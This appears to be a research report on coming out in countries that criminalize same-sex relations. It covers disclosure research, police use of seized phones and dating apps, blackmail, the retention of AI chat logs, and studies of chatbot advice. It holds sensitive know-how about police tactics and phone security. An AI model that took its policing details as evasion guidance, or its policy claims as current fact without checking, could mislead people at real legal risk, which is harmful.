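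The measure of isolation was based on whether men had people they could count on, for example in an emergency. A man in Dakar who may need somewhere to sleep faces a similar practical question. One reliable friend could make him much less isolated in this sense, and he wouldn't have to come out to anyone else.

This study is also limited because it compared men who had arrived at different times instead of following the same men over the years. Some who stayed unhappy may have gone home, which would make the long-term residents look healthier. Among another 4,714 men who had moved to a more hostile country, length of stay made no such difference. The researchers suspect this is because many of them had moved as adults, for work or to join a partner. The effect of moving therefore depends partly on who moves and why.

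### How far this applies where same-sex relations are a crime

None of the 28 countries in the 2012 survey punished same-sex relations. The survey of men included Lebanon, which has a law against sex "contrary to nature," and many of the movers must have been born in criminalizing countries. But the movers had already left when they answered, so if a man feels better in Berlin five years after leaving Lagos, that doesn't show whether he should have come out in Lagos.

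Pachankis and Bränström tried to project the European results onto the rest of the world. They estimated that 83% of lesbian, gay and bisexual people conceal their orientation from all or most others, with about 95% in the Middle East and North Africa and 90% in sub-Saharan Africa. Their formula is simple:

*share concealing* = 0.807 + 0.054 × *structural stigma score*

The score ran from −12 in the least hostile countries to 8 in the most hostile. The lowest score gives about 16% and the highest gives 124%, which is impossible, so the researchers capped the result at 100%. The straight line that fits Europe evidently becomes inaccurate somewhere before it reaches the countries this report covers. Pachankis and Bränström called for research from outside the West to improve the estimate.

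The 83% also rests on a broad definition of closeted, which includes anyone who is open to no more than "a few" people in each group. A woman in Kampala who has told two friends, a cousin and her doctor would be counted in the 95%, 90% or 83%, although she has four people to talk to.

Research in criminalizing countries shows more about how common abuse is than about how disclosure affects it. In 2009 Stefan Baral and colleagues published a survey of 537 men in Malawi, Namibia and Botswana who had had sex with men, which all three countries criminalized at the time. About 42% reported at least one abuse, such as blackmail or being denied housing or health care. That figure combines men who were open with men who were secretive, so it doesn't show whether a user who told his brother would be more likely to be blackmailed. Telling his family might make blackmail less likely, since a blackmailer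 could no longer threaten to tell them, though he could still threaten to go to the police.

The arrests and press leaks in Senegal prove that the danger is real. But a mother who learns of her son's sexuality from a newspaper also faces a public scandal. She might have reacted differently if he had told her privately a year earlier, though nobody knows how often families would.

*Mental Health Status and Associated Contributing Factors among Gay Men in China* found that most of the men it studied kept their orientation private and some had married women, but neither choice protected them from mental health problems. China doesn't criminalize same-sex relations, though family pressure there can be intense. The result is a reason not to tell a man that hiding his orientation or marrying a woman will solve his problem.

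Better data may be hard to get even with enough money, because surveys can miss people who are too frightened to answer questions about their sexuality, as well as those for whom disclosure went worst, such as people who were jailed or lost their phones after coming out. Researchers can still reach people outside Europe. *Structural stigma shapes LGBTQ+ mental health and well-being across countries* (2022) mentions a study, conducted with the BBC, of lesbian, gay and bisexual people from 113 countries.

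People choose whom to tell, and a larger sample wouldn't correct for that. Suppose that 80 of every 100 gay men who told their mothers said it went well. A man who has kept silent can't conclude that he has an 80% chance, because the men who spoke probably had kinder mothers, and he may have stayed silent for a good reason. He could also be too pessimistic, since anxiety can make people expect rejection from someone who would have accepted them. Most of these studies also question people only once, so they can't show whether openness made people happier or happier people were more willing to be open. *Structural stigma and 7-year improvement in life satisfaction* (Bränström and Pachankis, 2022) compared answers from different people in 2012 and 2019. It found that life satisfaction had risen in all 28 countries, but it can't show what happened to anyone who came out in between.

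### Telling one person

An adviser can't tell a user how likely disclosure is to help or harm her, but the evidence still favors some kinds of disclosure over others. *Toward a More Relational Model of Sexual Minority Identity Concealment* points out that each new encounter calls for another decision about what to reveal, so coming out is more than a single event. In selective disclosure, a person tells a few chosen people and expects them to keep it private, whereas in public disclosure she no longer controls who knows. Most of the benefits in these studies come from support and belonging, which a few people can provide, while much of the danger depends on how widely the news spreads.

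Telling one well-chosen person is the easiest form of coming out to defend. Suppes and colleagues cite a diary study in which people felt less depressed and anxious on days when they were more open, largely because they received more support. The study didn't take place under a law like Senegal's, but there is no obvious reason why frightened people would need support less. An assistant can reasonably tell a lonely user that having one person who knows often helps.

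It should spend more effort on helping him choose that person. Affection isn't enough, because a loving sister may confide in a husband who would go to the police. Useful questions include whether she has kept other secrets, whom she tells things to, and what she would lose by keeping this one. He can also mention a news story about an arrest before he tells her anything. If she says the man deserved it, he has learned at little risk that she may not be safe to tell. Her silence would tell him less, since she may be afraid as well.

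A man who comes out also puts the person he tells at risk where the law punishes support, as in Senegal, or may soon require people to report, as in Ghana. He can limit that risk by not naming his partner, which also protects the partner, who hasn't agreed to be named.

The risk of exposure grows with each person told, as it does with each date. If five friends each have an independent 5% chance of letting the secret slip, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. It can still be reasonable to confide in friends, but the added risk is a reason to see how the first conversation turns out before starting the second.

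### Telling the family

A family is harder to predict because its members talk to one another, so a person who tells his mother may also be telling his father, uncles and grandmother. Telling family can also help more, since their support eases minority stress and relatives who know can help him find a lawyer or resist a blackmailer.

Coming out to relatives doesn't always end the hiding. *Re‐theorizing the Sexual Minority Closet*, a study of queer South Asian women, describes how some people go back to hiding after their parents react badly. A daughter may stop mentioning her girlfriend, or her parents may order her not to tell the rest of the family. She then lives with the consequences of telling them and still has most of the strain of hiding. A user who hopes that one conversation will end years of lying should know that this can happen.

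An assistant can't predict from the evidence whether a user's parents will come to accept him or throw him out, but it can ask how they have treated other relatives who disappointed them, such as a daughter who became pregnant or a son who left the faith. He also doesn't have to tell the whole family at once. If one aunt is likely to be sympathetic, speaking to her first may give him an ally, though she could also be the one who tells others. If the family already knows without discussing it, he may decide that he has nothing to gain by telling them.

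### Being publicly out

Recommending public disclosure in a criminalizing country has the least research support. Most studies find that more open people experience more prejudice, and someone who comes out publicly can't limit the audience to people who wish them well. Where promoting homosexuality is a crime, the statement itself may lead to a charge. Someone who posts about his boyfriend may also expose the boyfriend.

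Some people choose to come out anyway. Pachankis and Bränström note that concealment reduces the visibility that equal rights depend on, and someone has to become visible first. An activist in Accra may decide that this is worth going to prison for. An assistant can respect her decision and help her prepare, but the benefit she has in mind is mostly for others and may come decades later, so it would be wrong to present coming out as good for her mental health.

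### Who pays the rent

Dependence on relatives changes the answer more than almost any other fact a user could mention. Consider two women in Kampala who both want to tell their fathers. One is 34, rents her own flat and works for a company where her relatives have no influence. The other is 19 and lives with her father, who pays her university fees. If both fathers are furious, the first woman loses a relationship and may still face blackmail or arrest. The second could also lose her home, food and university fees in one evening, which would make her easier to exploit.

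An assistant therefore shouldn't answer "Should I tell my father?" until it knows roughly how the user lives. It can ask one or two questions, such as "Do you live with him, or depend on him for money?" and "If it went badly tonight, where would you sleep?" If the user has no answer to the second, there is a good case for plainly advising them to wait.

Financial independence doesn't make coming out safe. A man who supports his parents may be right that they can't afford to reject him, but a brother who wants to inherit the house may reject him anyway. The state can also arrest him whatever his income. Independence does, however, give someone a way to leave if the conversation goes badly.

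Waiting has its own drawback, because a user told at 19 to wait until she is independent may still be waiting at 30. The advice is more honest if it comes with a plan. She could keep some savings where her father can't reach them, hold on to her own identity papers, and find a friend who would take her in for a month. These steps don't commit her to coming out, and they would also help if someone else outed her to her father.

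## How phones, dating apps and chat records become evidence

A woman in Kampala who has never told anyone about her girlfriend may still have their messages and photographs on her phone, where anyone who can make her unlock it can see them. Good advice about whom to tell won't protect her from that.

Most of what researchers know about how police use phones against LGBTQ people comes from four investigations in the Middle East and North Africa. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organization based in London, surveyed app users for *LGBTQ Online* (2018). Rigot's *Digital Crime Scenes* (2022) relies on court files and interviews with defense lawyers. For *All This Terror Because of a Photo* (2023), Human Rights Watch interviewed people whom police or blackmailers had targeted online. ARTICLE 19 (2024) published a larger study of eight countries.

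| Investigation | Countries | Material |
|---|---|---|
| ARTICLE 19, 2018 | Egypt, Iran, Lebanon | 429 usable survey responses |
| *Digital Crime Scenes*, 2022 | Egypt, Lebanon, Tunisia | 21 interviews, 20 of them with lawyers; 29 court files |
| Human Rights Watch, 2023 | Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Tunisia | 120 interviews, 90 of them with LGBT people; 23 court files |
| ARTICLE 19, 2024 | Algeria, Egypt, Iran, Jordan, Lebanon, Morocco, Sudan, Tunisia | 93 interviews, over 5,000 survey responses, 15 focus groups |

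These investigations can't show how likely an arrest is. In ARTICLE 19's larger study, 54 of the 93 interviewees reported an arrest, but ARTICLE 19 had chosen people who had experienced arrest, abuse or violence. The investigations are also not fully independent of each other, because Afsaneh Rigot wrote *Digital Crime Scenes* and led ARTICLE 19's work. But Human Rights Watch describes much the same sequence of events, and so do officials in Senegal when they explain how they find suspects.

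### How the police reach someone

The best-known method is a fake profile. In September 2015, police arrested 11 people in the Agouza neighborhood of Giza, near Cairo. According to the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights, whose account ARTICLE 19 repeats, the police posed as someone interested in a relationship and got one man's address through private messages. With a prosecutor's permission, they raided his apartment, arrested him and eight others, then raided a second address. The 11 received sentences of three to 12 years.

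Sometimes the victim learns only at the police station that the man he met online is an officer. Yazid, a 27-year-old Egyptian, told Human Rights Watch that this happened to him with a man he had met on Grindr, a dating app for gay men. The officers beat him until he signed a confession to "practicing debauchery."

But in ARTICLE 19's larger study, only ten of the 54 interviewees who had been arrested described entrapment through an app. Police also stopped people in the street for how they looked, acted on reports from neighbors, or came across evidence while investigating something else. *Digital Crime Scenes* recounts that in 2015, two men were on their way to buy groceries when police near Beirut detained them because of their appearance and found a photograph of them kissing. A user who stays off dating apps but keeps such photographs is still at risk.

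Asking the police for help can also lead to an arrest. In Tunisia in 2018, a person whom Rigot calls Ali reported an assault by a former partner. The police asked about the relationship and dropped the assault case. Prosecutors then used pictures from Ali's and the former partner's phones to send both to prison. An Egyptian interviewee in ARTICLE 19's larger study went to a police station to collect a lost phone, bringing its box and receipt. The officer insisted on seeing the phone unlocked, and its background showed two men kissing in a television series. The officer started searching the phone but didn't find the apps, because the owner had hidden them.

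### What the police do with the phone

Human Rights Watch documented 45 arrests involving 40 people, and security forces searched the person's phone in every one, mostly by force or under threat. Seven of the people ARTICLE 19 interviewed had phones that unlocked with a fingerprint or face. Police made all seven unlock their phones this way and used violence against five of them.

A locked phone may not keep the police out. *Digital Crime Scenes* found no use of advanced forensic tools, but interviewees in Morocco and Tunisia later told ARTICLE 19 that police had got into their phones or accounts without their cooperation. A transgender woman in Lebanon watched officers connect her phone to a laptop and send her private photographs to one another. ARTICLE 19 suspects that some forces use commercial extraction software, but it doesn't know how common this is.

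The police look above all for photographs, which are hard to explain away. Of the 93 interviewees, 17 said that police had used photos or videos against them, 13 mentioned messages and ten mentioned dating apps. Having an app like Grindr on a phone can be enough evidence by itself, but police usually have to open a general dating app like Tinder to find anything they can use. In Sudan, officers threatened a man with an anal examination after finding only the word "habibi," a common Arabic endearment, in his messages. A prosecutor in one of Rigot's cases relied on a text that read "I like you."

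Every person Rigot interviewed mentioned evidence from WhatsApp. So if a man deletes Grindr but keeps a year of messages to his boyfriend, the police could still read those messages.

Police also need to show that an account belongs to the suspect. Phone numbers help, because most of the countries ARTICLE 19 studied register each one under a national identity number. In one Egyptian case, investigators typed the number into Truecaller, an app that matches numbers to names, and found the suspect's picture. An Egyptian lawyer said the most damaging evidence usually appears when people move from a dating app to WhatsApp, because that ties a flirtation under a false name to a registered number.

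Police who find no evidence on a phone may fabricate it, and no privacy setting can protect a user from that. Former detainees told Human Rights Watch that officers had installed dating apps on their phones, uploaded photos and invented chats. Amar, a 25-year-old transgender woman in Jordan, said that officers used her phone to send messages to each other and took screenshots of the conversations.

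### From one phone to the next

Police also use a seized phone to find other people. Amar said officers copied contact details from her WhatsApp chats to entrap her friends. Seven of ARTICLE 19's 93 interviewees described police calling people from their contact lists or messages. In Lebanon, police wrote to a transgender woman's contacts in her name, but nobody believed the messages because everyone knew she couldn't read or write.

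The arrests in Senegal suggest how far this can spread. Gendarmes detained 12 men in Dakar in February, and an activist quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Senegal Arrests 12 Men Using Punitive Anti-LGBT Laws* (2026) said community health workers were extremely worried that their contact details would be found on the men's phones. By late June, according to Human Rights Watch, the gendarmes at Keur Massar had arrested a 101st suspect. In *Αν με πιάσουν, τελείωσα* ("If they catch me, I'm finished"), published by the Greek magazine LiFO, a man the magazine calls Latir said that about ten of his friends had disappeared within a few months, some into prison and others to Gambia or Morocco. He said he might talk to a man in the morning and hear of his arrest that night.

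A man can be caught through a friend's carelessness even if he is careful himself. An assistant that helps him clean up his phone should also suggest that he talk to the people who have his number and photographs.

### What happens in court

Courts later dismiss or overturn many of these cases. Human Rights Watch documented 20 cases in which security forces in Egypt, Iraq and Jordan entrapped people online, 16 of which led to an arrest. Those 16 people spent between four days and three months in pretrial detention and received sentences of one month to two years. Appeal courts overturned 14 of the convictions and shortened the other two sentences. In Senegal, a judge dismissed charges against 28 of 99 men in a single case on August 7, 2026, according to Erasing 76 Crimes' *People accused of homosexuality—who are later released—are being destroyed by the media* (2026).

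These figures don't mean a user can rely on the courts. The 16 had spent time in detention before the appeal judges ruled, and many people described torture or sexual assault in detention. The title of the Senegalese article describes what can happen after release.

Prosecutors may also use a different law from the one a user has heard of. Egyptian lawyers told Rigot that prosecutors were increasingly adding cybercrime charges. These cases go to economic courts, which accept weaker evidence and impose higher penalties. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone had sex, only that there was a violation of Egyptian "family principles or values." In ARTICLE 19's 2018 survey, two people said they had spent months in detention in Egypt over images on their phones, although they hadn't had sex with anyone. An assistant would therefore be dangerously wrong to tell an Egyptian user that only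 sexual acts are punishable.

### Blackmail

Blackmailers and robbers also use fake profiles, and often pretend to be police. In ARTICLE 19's survey, 1,374 people answered questions about abuse by someone other than the state. Of these, 319 said someone had extorted them by threatening to out them, and 291 said they had been robbed.

Blackmail victims who go to the police, as they are usually advised to do, can be arrested themselves. Human Rights Watch documented 17 cases of extortion by private individuals in four countries. Six of the victims went to the police, who arrested all six. A court in Jordan sentenced one of them to six months for "promoting prostitution online," a sentence later reduced to one month and a fine. As far as the six knew, none of the blackmailers was prosecuted.

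Six cases are few, but an assistant should take them seriously because they contradict such common advice. In these countries it would be safer to suggest a lawyer or a local LGBTQ group first. The threats that incriminate the blackmailer may also reveal the victim's sexuality. One solution is to send copies to a trusted person abroad and then delete the originals from the phone.

Reporting the blackmailer's account to the platform is less risky but may achieve little. In the harassment cases Human Rights Watch studied, platforms removed none of the posts victims reported. Human Rights Watch (2024) and several regional groups later started a campaign to make Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, do more.

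### Which precautions help

Local groups and dating apps commonly advise users to hide their location, disguise the app's icon, set messages to disappear, check who a contact is and decide in advance whom to call if they are arrested. No one has compared arrest rates between people who follow this advice and people who don't, so the evidence consists mostly of individual stories.

ARTICLE 19's 2018 survey found that location tracking was not the main risk, although it became the most publicized one after reports in 2014 that Egyptian police were finding people through Grindr's location feature. Two respondents thought someone had found them that way, and neither could prove it. Turning the feature off has little downside, but it doesn't protect users who have invited a policeman to their home.

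**Disguising the app.** Grindr lets users replace its icon with a less recognizable one. When ARTICLE 19 asked 5,018 people how they protected themselves, 45% mentioned disguising apps, more than any other method. One Egyptian interviewee changed a dating app's icon and name and told the police he had forgotten his social media passwords. They held him overnight but released him without charge. ARTICLE 19 credits the disguise, though what he said about the passwords may have mattered just as much. The organization also isn't neutral about the feature, because it helped Grindr introduce it.

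Notifications can also expose a phone's owner despite a disguise. In Morocco, colleagues of a gay policeman recognized the sound of a Grindr notification at his station. An Egyptian who had followed all the usual safety advice was about to be released after a street search when an explicit WhatsApp message appeared on the screen. Turning off notifications and message previews would have prevented both incidents, and it is probably the easiest precaution to recommend.

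**Disappearing messages.** Sixteen of the 20 lawyers Rigot interviewed, who had seen what prosecutors used in court, brought up messages that delete themselves. The other person can still take screenshots, however, and an officer behind a fake profile will keep copies. Prosecutors can also build a case from circumstantial evidence when they find no explicit messages.

**Carrying less.** Police arrested an Egyptian man who had a basic phone with nothing on it, then let him go. His friends had smartphones and got six months each. The phone may not be the only reason he was released, because he was also dressed conventionally and could pass as straight. Few people can leave their smartphone at home every day, but a user can do so when going to a police station or past a known checkpoint.

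A false name helps only until the user shares a phone number registered to them. Keeping the conversation on the dating app avoids that, but then the app has to stay on the phone, where it may be evidence. A sex worker in Morocco deleted Grindr before meeting certain clients and reinstalled it later, which helped during at least one arrest.

**Checking who the contact is.** People who use these apps want to stay anonymous but know exactly who everyone else is, and they can't all have both. In the 2018 survey, 86% of respondents were anxious about sharing their real name. Tunisian researchers who worked with ARTICLE 19 say that when both people reveal almost nothing, they often end up meeting in a private place, which can be more dangerous.

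A user should therefore check a contact before sharing anything that could identify him, perhaps by a short video call or through a mutual friend. One man looked up his date's number on Truecaller and found that the date was a detective, but he had already sent him his photos and address. When he tried to withdraw, the detective threatened him, and he had to change his number and address. Even a message from a friend may come from an officer holding the friend's phone. The Lebanese woman's contacts escaped because they knew something about her that the police didn't. Friends can use the same method by agreeing on a question that only they could answer.

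Many people in the 2018 survey wanted to know what to do if they were arrested. One complained that users knew nothing and wanted to be told the possible consequences of getting caught. A user can memorize the number of a lawyer or local group, since the police will take the phone. A Tunisian interviewee had saved his mother's number under a nickname, so officers who wanted to call her couldn't find it.

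It is much harder to say whether someone should refuse to unlock a phone. An Egyptian interviewee refused to unlock his except in front of a prosecutor, so that the police couldn't tamper with it. He had already replaced the Facebook account they were looking for, and the prosecutor's office released him. A woman in Lebanon refused until an officer threatened her with rape, then unlocked her phone but set it to lock again after five minutes. Fifteen of the 93 interviewees had taken similar risks, such as breaking the phone or hiding it in a bra. An assistant can explain what others have done, but it shouldn't tell someone to resist an officer who may beat them.

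Some apps send their own warnings. In March 2023, Grindr warned its users in Egypt after alleged entrapments and arrests, according to an NBC News report listed by the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard. Respondents to the 2018 survey generally thought such advice was good but wanted more, especially about the law.

Governments can make these choices worse by restricting the apps. When Malaysia blocks a dating site, for example, a user may turn to an unofficial copy of the app, which could be less safe. Iranians face a similar problem because some apps reject Iranian phone numbers. Some Iranians rent a foreign number to open a Tinder account, which ARTICLE 19 considers a security risk.

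Telling people to avoid dating apps would probably fail. In the 2018 survey, 60% said they would keep using them despite the danger, and only 15% had chosen an app because it seemed secure. Most chose apps their contacts already used, and the police look there too. These findings support offering help along with a warning. ARTICLE 19 deliberately omitted respondents' methods of protecting themselves from its 2018 summary. An assistant that explains a method to every user who asks will also explain it to the police, so it should favor precautions that still work when the police know about them, such as keeping fewer photographs.

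### The conversation with the assistant

A conversation with an AI assistant can become the same kind of evidence. Having ChatGPT on a phone isn't suspicious in the way having Grindr is, but the chat history may be more revealing than anything on WhatsApp. A man who writes only "see you at eight" to his boyfriend may tell an assistant that they have been together for two years and are afraid of the landlord.

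*Build for Everyone* (2026), a report on AI by the American LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD, suggests that someone preparing to come out could use a chatbot to practice what to say. This is good advice in Amsterdam, but in Dakar, where same-sex relations are a crime, the practice leaves a written statement that could be used as evidence, because the user tells his mother he is gay in a chat saved under his own account.

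*Digital Crime Scenes* found that police in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia took evidence from people's devices rather than requesting it from companies. For most users, therefore, the chat history that an officer or a brother can scroll through is a more immediate danger than the copy on the AI company's servers. Assistants usually title each conversation, so a list of past chats may show "Coming out to mother" before anyone opens a chat. The history also appears on any other device where the user is signed in, such as a family computer.

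Deleting a conversation removes it from the chat history but may not remove everything the assistant has stored about the user. ChatGPT, for example, can save facts as separate "memories," and OpenAI has told users that deleting a chat doesn't delete them. A man who has erased every conversation about his boyfriend might still have the boyfriend's name in his settings. The assistant could also mention the boyfriend in an unrelated answer about dinner while a cousin is reading over the user's shoulder. Someone in this position would be safer turning memory off and using a temporary chat, which doesn't appear in the history.

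**What the company keeps.** Deleting a chat from the phone doesn't immediately erase the company's copy. OpenAI has said it deletes its copy within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep chats for up to five years if users let it train its models on them, and for 30 days otherwise. Google has told Gemini users that it may keep chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, even after the user deletes them. In GO Magazine's *AI Is Failing LGBTQ+ People by Recommending Conversion Therapy*, Leanna Garfield of GLAAD says that many major AI companies store conversations indefinitely, often by default.

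A court can override a company's promise to delete chats. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had deleted themselves. OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats ended that September. Because courts can issue such orders, an assistant shouldn't promise a user that a deleted conversation is gone.

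OpenAI reported 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from 132 accounts. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but they are now old. American law generally restricts companies from giving the content of communications directly to foreign police, so police in Senegal, for example, would usually have to go through the US government. It isn't settled how far this protects chats with an AI.

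The US government would have reason to refuse a request about consensual sex, which is not a crime in the United States. But prosecutors can add other charges, and a request that mentioned only those might look ordinary. The 99 men in the Senegalese case also faced accusations of criminal conspiracy and money laundering. Users of other products may have less protection. A small company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model keeps records under its own policy, and a company with staff in the user's country may find it hard to refuse the local police.

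Many countries protect what people tell a lawyer or doctor from disclosure in court. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT have no such protection. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't cover a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude. A user who has been arrested is therefore safer telling the details of the case only to a lawyer, if they can find one, and asking the assistant only general questions about procedure.

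### Has a chat log been used?

None of the four investigations describes a prosecution for same-sex conduct that relied on an AI chat log, and neither does the reporting on Senegal's arrests. This isn't strong evidence that users are safe. Rigot published *Digital Crime Scenes* eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ARTICLE 19 finished its interviews in August 2023, when far fewer people used AI assistants. Police who read everything on a phone also have no reason to skip its AI chats.

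Prosecutors have already used chatbot records in other kinds of cases. When the US government charged a man in October 2025 with starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, it cited things he had typed into ChatGPT. Chat logs would be at least as useful in a case about sexuality, where there is usually no victim or witness and the police depend on what the suspect has written.

### What the assistant can do about it

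In *GLAAD's CEO says AI bias puts LGBTQ+ people at risk* (Axios, 2026), GLAAD president Sarah Kate Ellis says AI models can work out who people are from the questions they ask, which is a real risk where being LGBTQ is a crime. GLAAD recommends that developers collect as little data as possible and make sure their systems never guess, track or expose a user's orientation or gender identity.

That rule is sound for stored profiles but harder to follow within a conversation, because good advice sometimes depends on noticing what a user hasn't said. A man in Dakar might write that he and a friend want to share a flat and that the neighbors have started talking. The assistant can help him deal with the neighbors without writing or saving a guess that he is gay.

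The need for privacy also conflicts with the need for detail. An assistant can't sensibly advise a woman about coming out to her father without knowing whether she lives with him, but each answer she gives makes the record more revealing. It can reduce the problem by asking only for facts that would change its advice, such as whether she depends on a relative for money. It doesn't need the relative's name, her girlfriend's name or the street where they live.

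It should raise this early, because a warning at the end comes after the user has typed everything. One or two sentences are enough:

> You don't need to give me any names. If someone else might look at your phone, you may want to use a temporary chat for this and turn off the memory setting.

The assistant shouldn't repeat this warning in every reply, or the user may stop reading it. It also shouldn't frighten people out of asking, because someone with nobody else to talk to may be worse off staying silent than leaving a record he can mostly delete.

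If a man has written, "I'm gay and I live in Dakar," the police can use that sentence whether the assistant affirms him or stays neutral. But the assistant can make the record worse by adding labels he hasn't used, which is another reason for it to keep to his own words.

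## What studies of chatbots show about their advice

To advise a man in Dakar well, an assistant has to notice where he lives, know the current law there, find out whether he depends on his father for a home, and suggest precautions that work even when the police know about them. Only experiments can show whether assistants do this. The few that come close to testing this mostly used models from 2023 and early 2024, which companies have since replaced. The most recent study surveyed users but didn't grade the answers they got.

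### Why people ask a chatbot

In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ, in August and September 2026. The survey described 15 situations involving mental health, gender and sexual health, or relationships, such as a clash between a person's values and their family's expectations. Respondents said whether they had asked a chatbot for advice in each situation, whether they would, and why.

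Some people turned to a chatbot because they had nobody else to ask or couldn't afford a therapist, and others because they wanted to avoid being judged. A lesbian respondent in a rural, religious area expected a chatbot to give better information than anyone in her daily life. Another respondent was still in the closet, so they had asked a chatbot how transitioning might affect their sexual orientation.

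These answers support the argument that isolated users may most need an accepting listener. They also suggest that an assistant's mistakes could be harmful. Several respondents considered chatbots neutral or objective, and one said that AI is "knowledgeable about everything." Someone who believes that probably won't check what an assistant says about the penal code.

Respondents who avoided chatbots worried about wrong answers, flattery and advice that ignored their circumstances. Some didn't want an AI company to know they were LGBTQ. One transgender man feared that the government might use chatbots to track transgender people, though he admitted this sounded like a conspiracy theory. His fear would seem more plausible in Senegal, where the police already search phones. Hobbs and colleagues point out that people who confide in a chatbot because they aren't out to anyone also have the most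 to lose if others see the record.

Averaged over the 15 situations, LGBTQ respondents were 8.5 percentage points less likely to have used a chatbot than respondents who were not LGBTQ. But only 13 respondents were not LGBTQ, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 18.6 points less likely to half a point more likely. Attitudes differed more clearly within the LGBTQ group, where about 73% of those who were not transgender felt positive about using chatbots, compared with 33% of transgender respondents.

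At most 17 of the 73 respondents could have been living in a country that criminalizes same-sex relations, and some of those 17 may be straight. They lived in 12 countries that the researchers don't name. The other 56 lived in the United States, South Africa, the United Kingdom, Brazil and Portugal, none of which punishes same-sex relations. After the first round, the researchers recruited only in the United States, partly because the answers from there had been better. They also excluded six people who had answered mainly in languages other than English, so a closeted man in Dakar who types in French, for example, would have had little chance of being included.

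The survey therefore can't show how common this use of chatbots is in Senegal. Isolation there could make people more likely to ask a chatbot, while fear of leaving a record could make them less likely.

### What changes when the user names a country or religion

Vicsek, Vancsó and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers*, tested whether chatbots change their answers to suit a user's background. They wrote eight hostile statements, for example that being gay is immoral or that gay people should not marry. Each had one version with no background, and the other four each added one detail about the speaker, that he lived in Russia, lived in Saudi Arabia, was an Orthodox Christian or was a conservative Muslim. On February 3, 2024, the researchers entered each of the 40 prompts ten times into ChatGPT 3.5 and ten times into Google's Bard, starting a new chat each time,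 and collected 800 answers.

Two of the researchers and a doctoral student then sorted the text of the answers into categories and counted the words in each. "Explicit support" meant supportive statements the chatbot made in its own voice or presented as fact, such as that homosexuality is a natural variation. If the chatbot attributed a supportive view to someone else, such as a psychological association, the coders called it "implicit support." They had separate categories for remarks that opinions differ, for calls to respect all opinions, and for vague praise of openness, which they called "empty slogans." Text with no bearing on support went into "other."

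| Speaker's stated background | ChatGPT, explicit support | Bard, explicit support | Bard, words of explicit support per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 54% | 71 |
| Russia | 11% | 54% | 121 |
| Saudi Arabia | 9% | 53% | 98 |
| Orthodox Christian | 8% | 28% | 62 |
| Conservative Muslim | 8% | 28% | 47 |

On average, explicit support fell from 14% to 9% of the words in ChatGPT's answers when the speaker gave a background. In Bard's answers, the share held steady for the two countries but fell by about half for the two religions.

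The percentages can mislead because Bard wrote longer answers when it knew the speaker's background. The last column, calculated from the researchers' word counts, shows that an Orthodox Christian got only slightly fewer words of explicit support than a speaker who gave no background, although support's share of the answer halved. A conservative Muslim got about a third fewer, and people who said they lived in Russia or Saudi Arabia got more. ChatGPT's answers stayed about the same length, so its support fell in words as well as in percentages.

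Neither chatbot became hostile to gay people, and explicit support for anti-LGBTQ opinions stayed below 2% of the words throughout. ChatGPT instead wrote more about how opinions differ. The researchers also measured cultural relativism by counting passages in which a chatbot attributed disagreement to culture or religion and asked for respect for all sides. These passages made up 13% of ChatGPT's words when the speaker gave no background, 18% when he lived in Saudi Arabia and 24% when he was a conservative Muslim. Bard relied more on human rights, devoting 24% of its words to rights-based support when the speaker lived in Saudi Arabia but only 5% when he was a conservative Muslim. Vicsek and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because people often discuss countries in terms of human rights and religions in terms of values.

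This could matter to a gay man who is also a devout Muslim, since mentioning his faith might get him a less supportive answer. The experiment didn't test this, because every prompt came from someone hostile to gay people and none from an LGBTQ person seeking advice. If a man says that he is a Muslim and that homosexuality is a sin, a chatbot may have good reason to discuss his faith before disagreeing with him. It would have no such reason to be less supportive of a frightened young gay man who mentions his mosque, but these 800 answers don't show whether the chatbots would have treated the two differently.

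The coding also wasn't designed to find warnings. Coders put purely informative sentences in "other," so a sentence explaining that Saudi Arabia can execute people for same-sex acts would count as neither supportive nor unsupportive. An answer could therefore score very well on support without mentioning the death penalty, which a gay man in Riyadh needs to know about. Saudi Arabia was the only criminalizing country in the experiment, since Russia doesn't punish same-sex acts.

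The researchers wrote all their prompts in English and suspected that other languages would produce larger differences. *The Colorful Future of LLMs* (Lissak, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence against this. Native speakers translated questions from young LGBTQ people into Hebrew, Russian and Arabic, and ChatGPT was as supportive in those languages as in English. Lissak, Calderon and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had translated its English training examples into the other languages.

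### Supportive answers that overlook danger

In July 2023, Lissak and colleagues asked ChatGPT questions while posing as young LGBTQ people. In one conversation, they posed as a boy from Afghanistan and asked whether to tell his school friends about his sexual orientation. ChatGPT did not mention that he could face the death penalty.

A single conversation can't show how often chatbots omit this warning, but the omission is serious. The boy could have read a friendly answer and gone to school the next day without a warning that might have changed his mind. The warning would need careful wording, because lists of countries with the death penalty for same-sex acts differ on whether to include Afghanistan. An assistant could accurately tell the boy that execution is possible without claiming that a written statute requires it.

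In another conversation, a girl from an ultra-Orthodox Jewish community asked whether it was all right to be attracted to women. ChatGPT reassured her and suggested that she talk to a trusted rabbi with experience of the subject. The researchers object that such a rabbi might well send her to conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation and has been linked to suicide. She may also have no way of knowing which rabbi to trust. Another girl asked about looking queer, and ChatGPT told her to stay confident in her choices if others criticized her. It didn't ask who might criticize her or what they might do. The researchers mention that a man in Israel murdered his sister that June because of her queer identity and appearance.

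The answers also depended on how the user gave the details. ChatGPT replied at length when the ultra-Orthodox girl gave them one at a time. When she put everything in one message, it ignored her age and made a general remark about different cultures and beliefs.

When she mentioned that she was a teenager, she also saw a notice about a possible content violation. In the experiment by Vicsek and colleagues, the same kind of notice appeared above every answer ChatGPT gave to a hostile statement when the user stated no background. A girl who sees such a notice might conclude that being gay is forbidden. In Dakar, she might also fear that the company has reported her.

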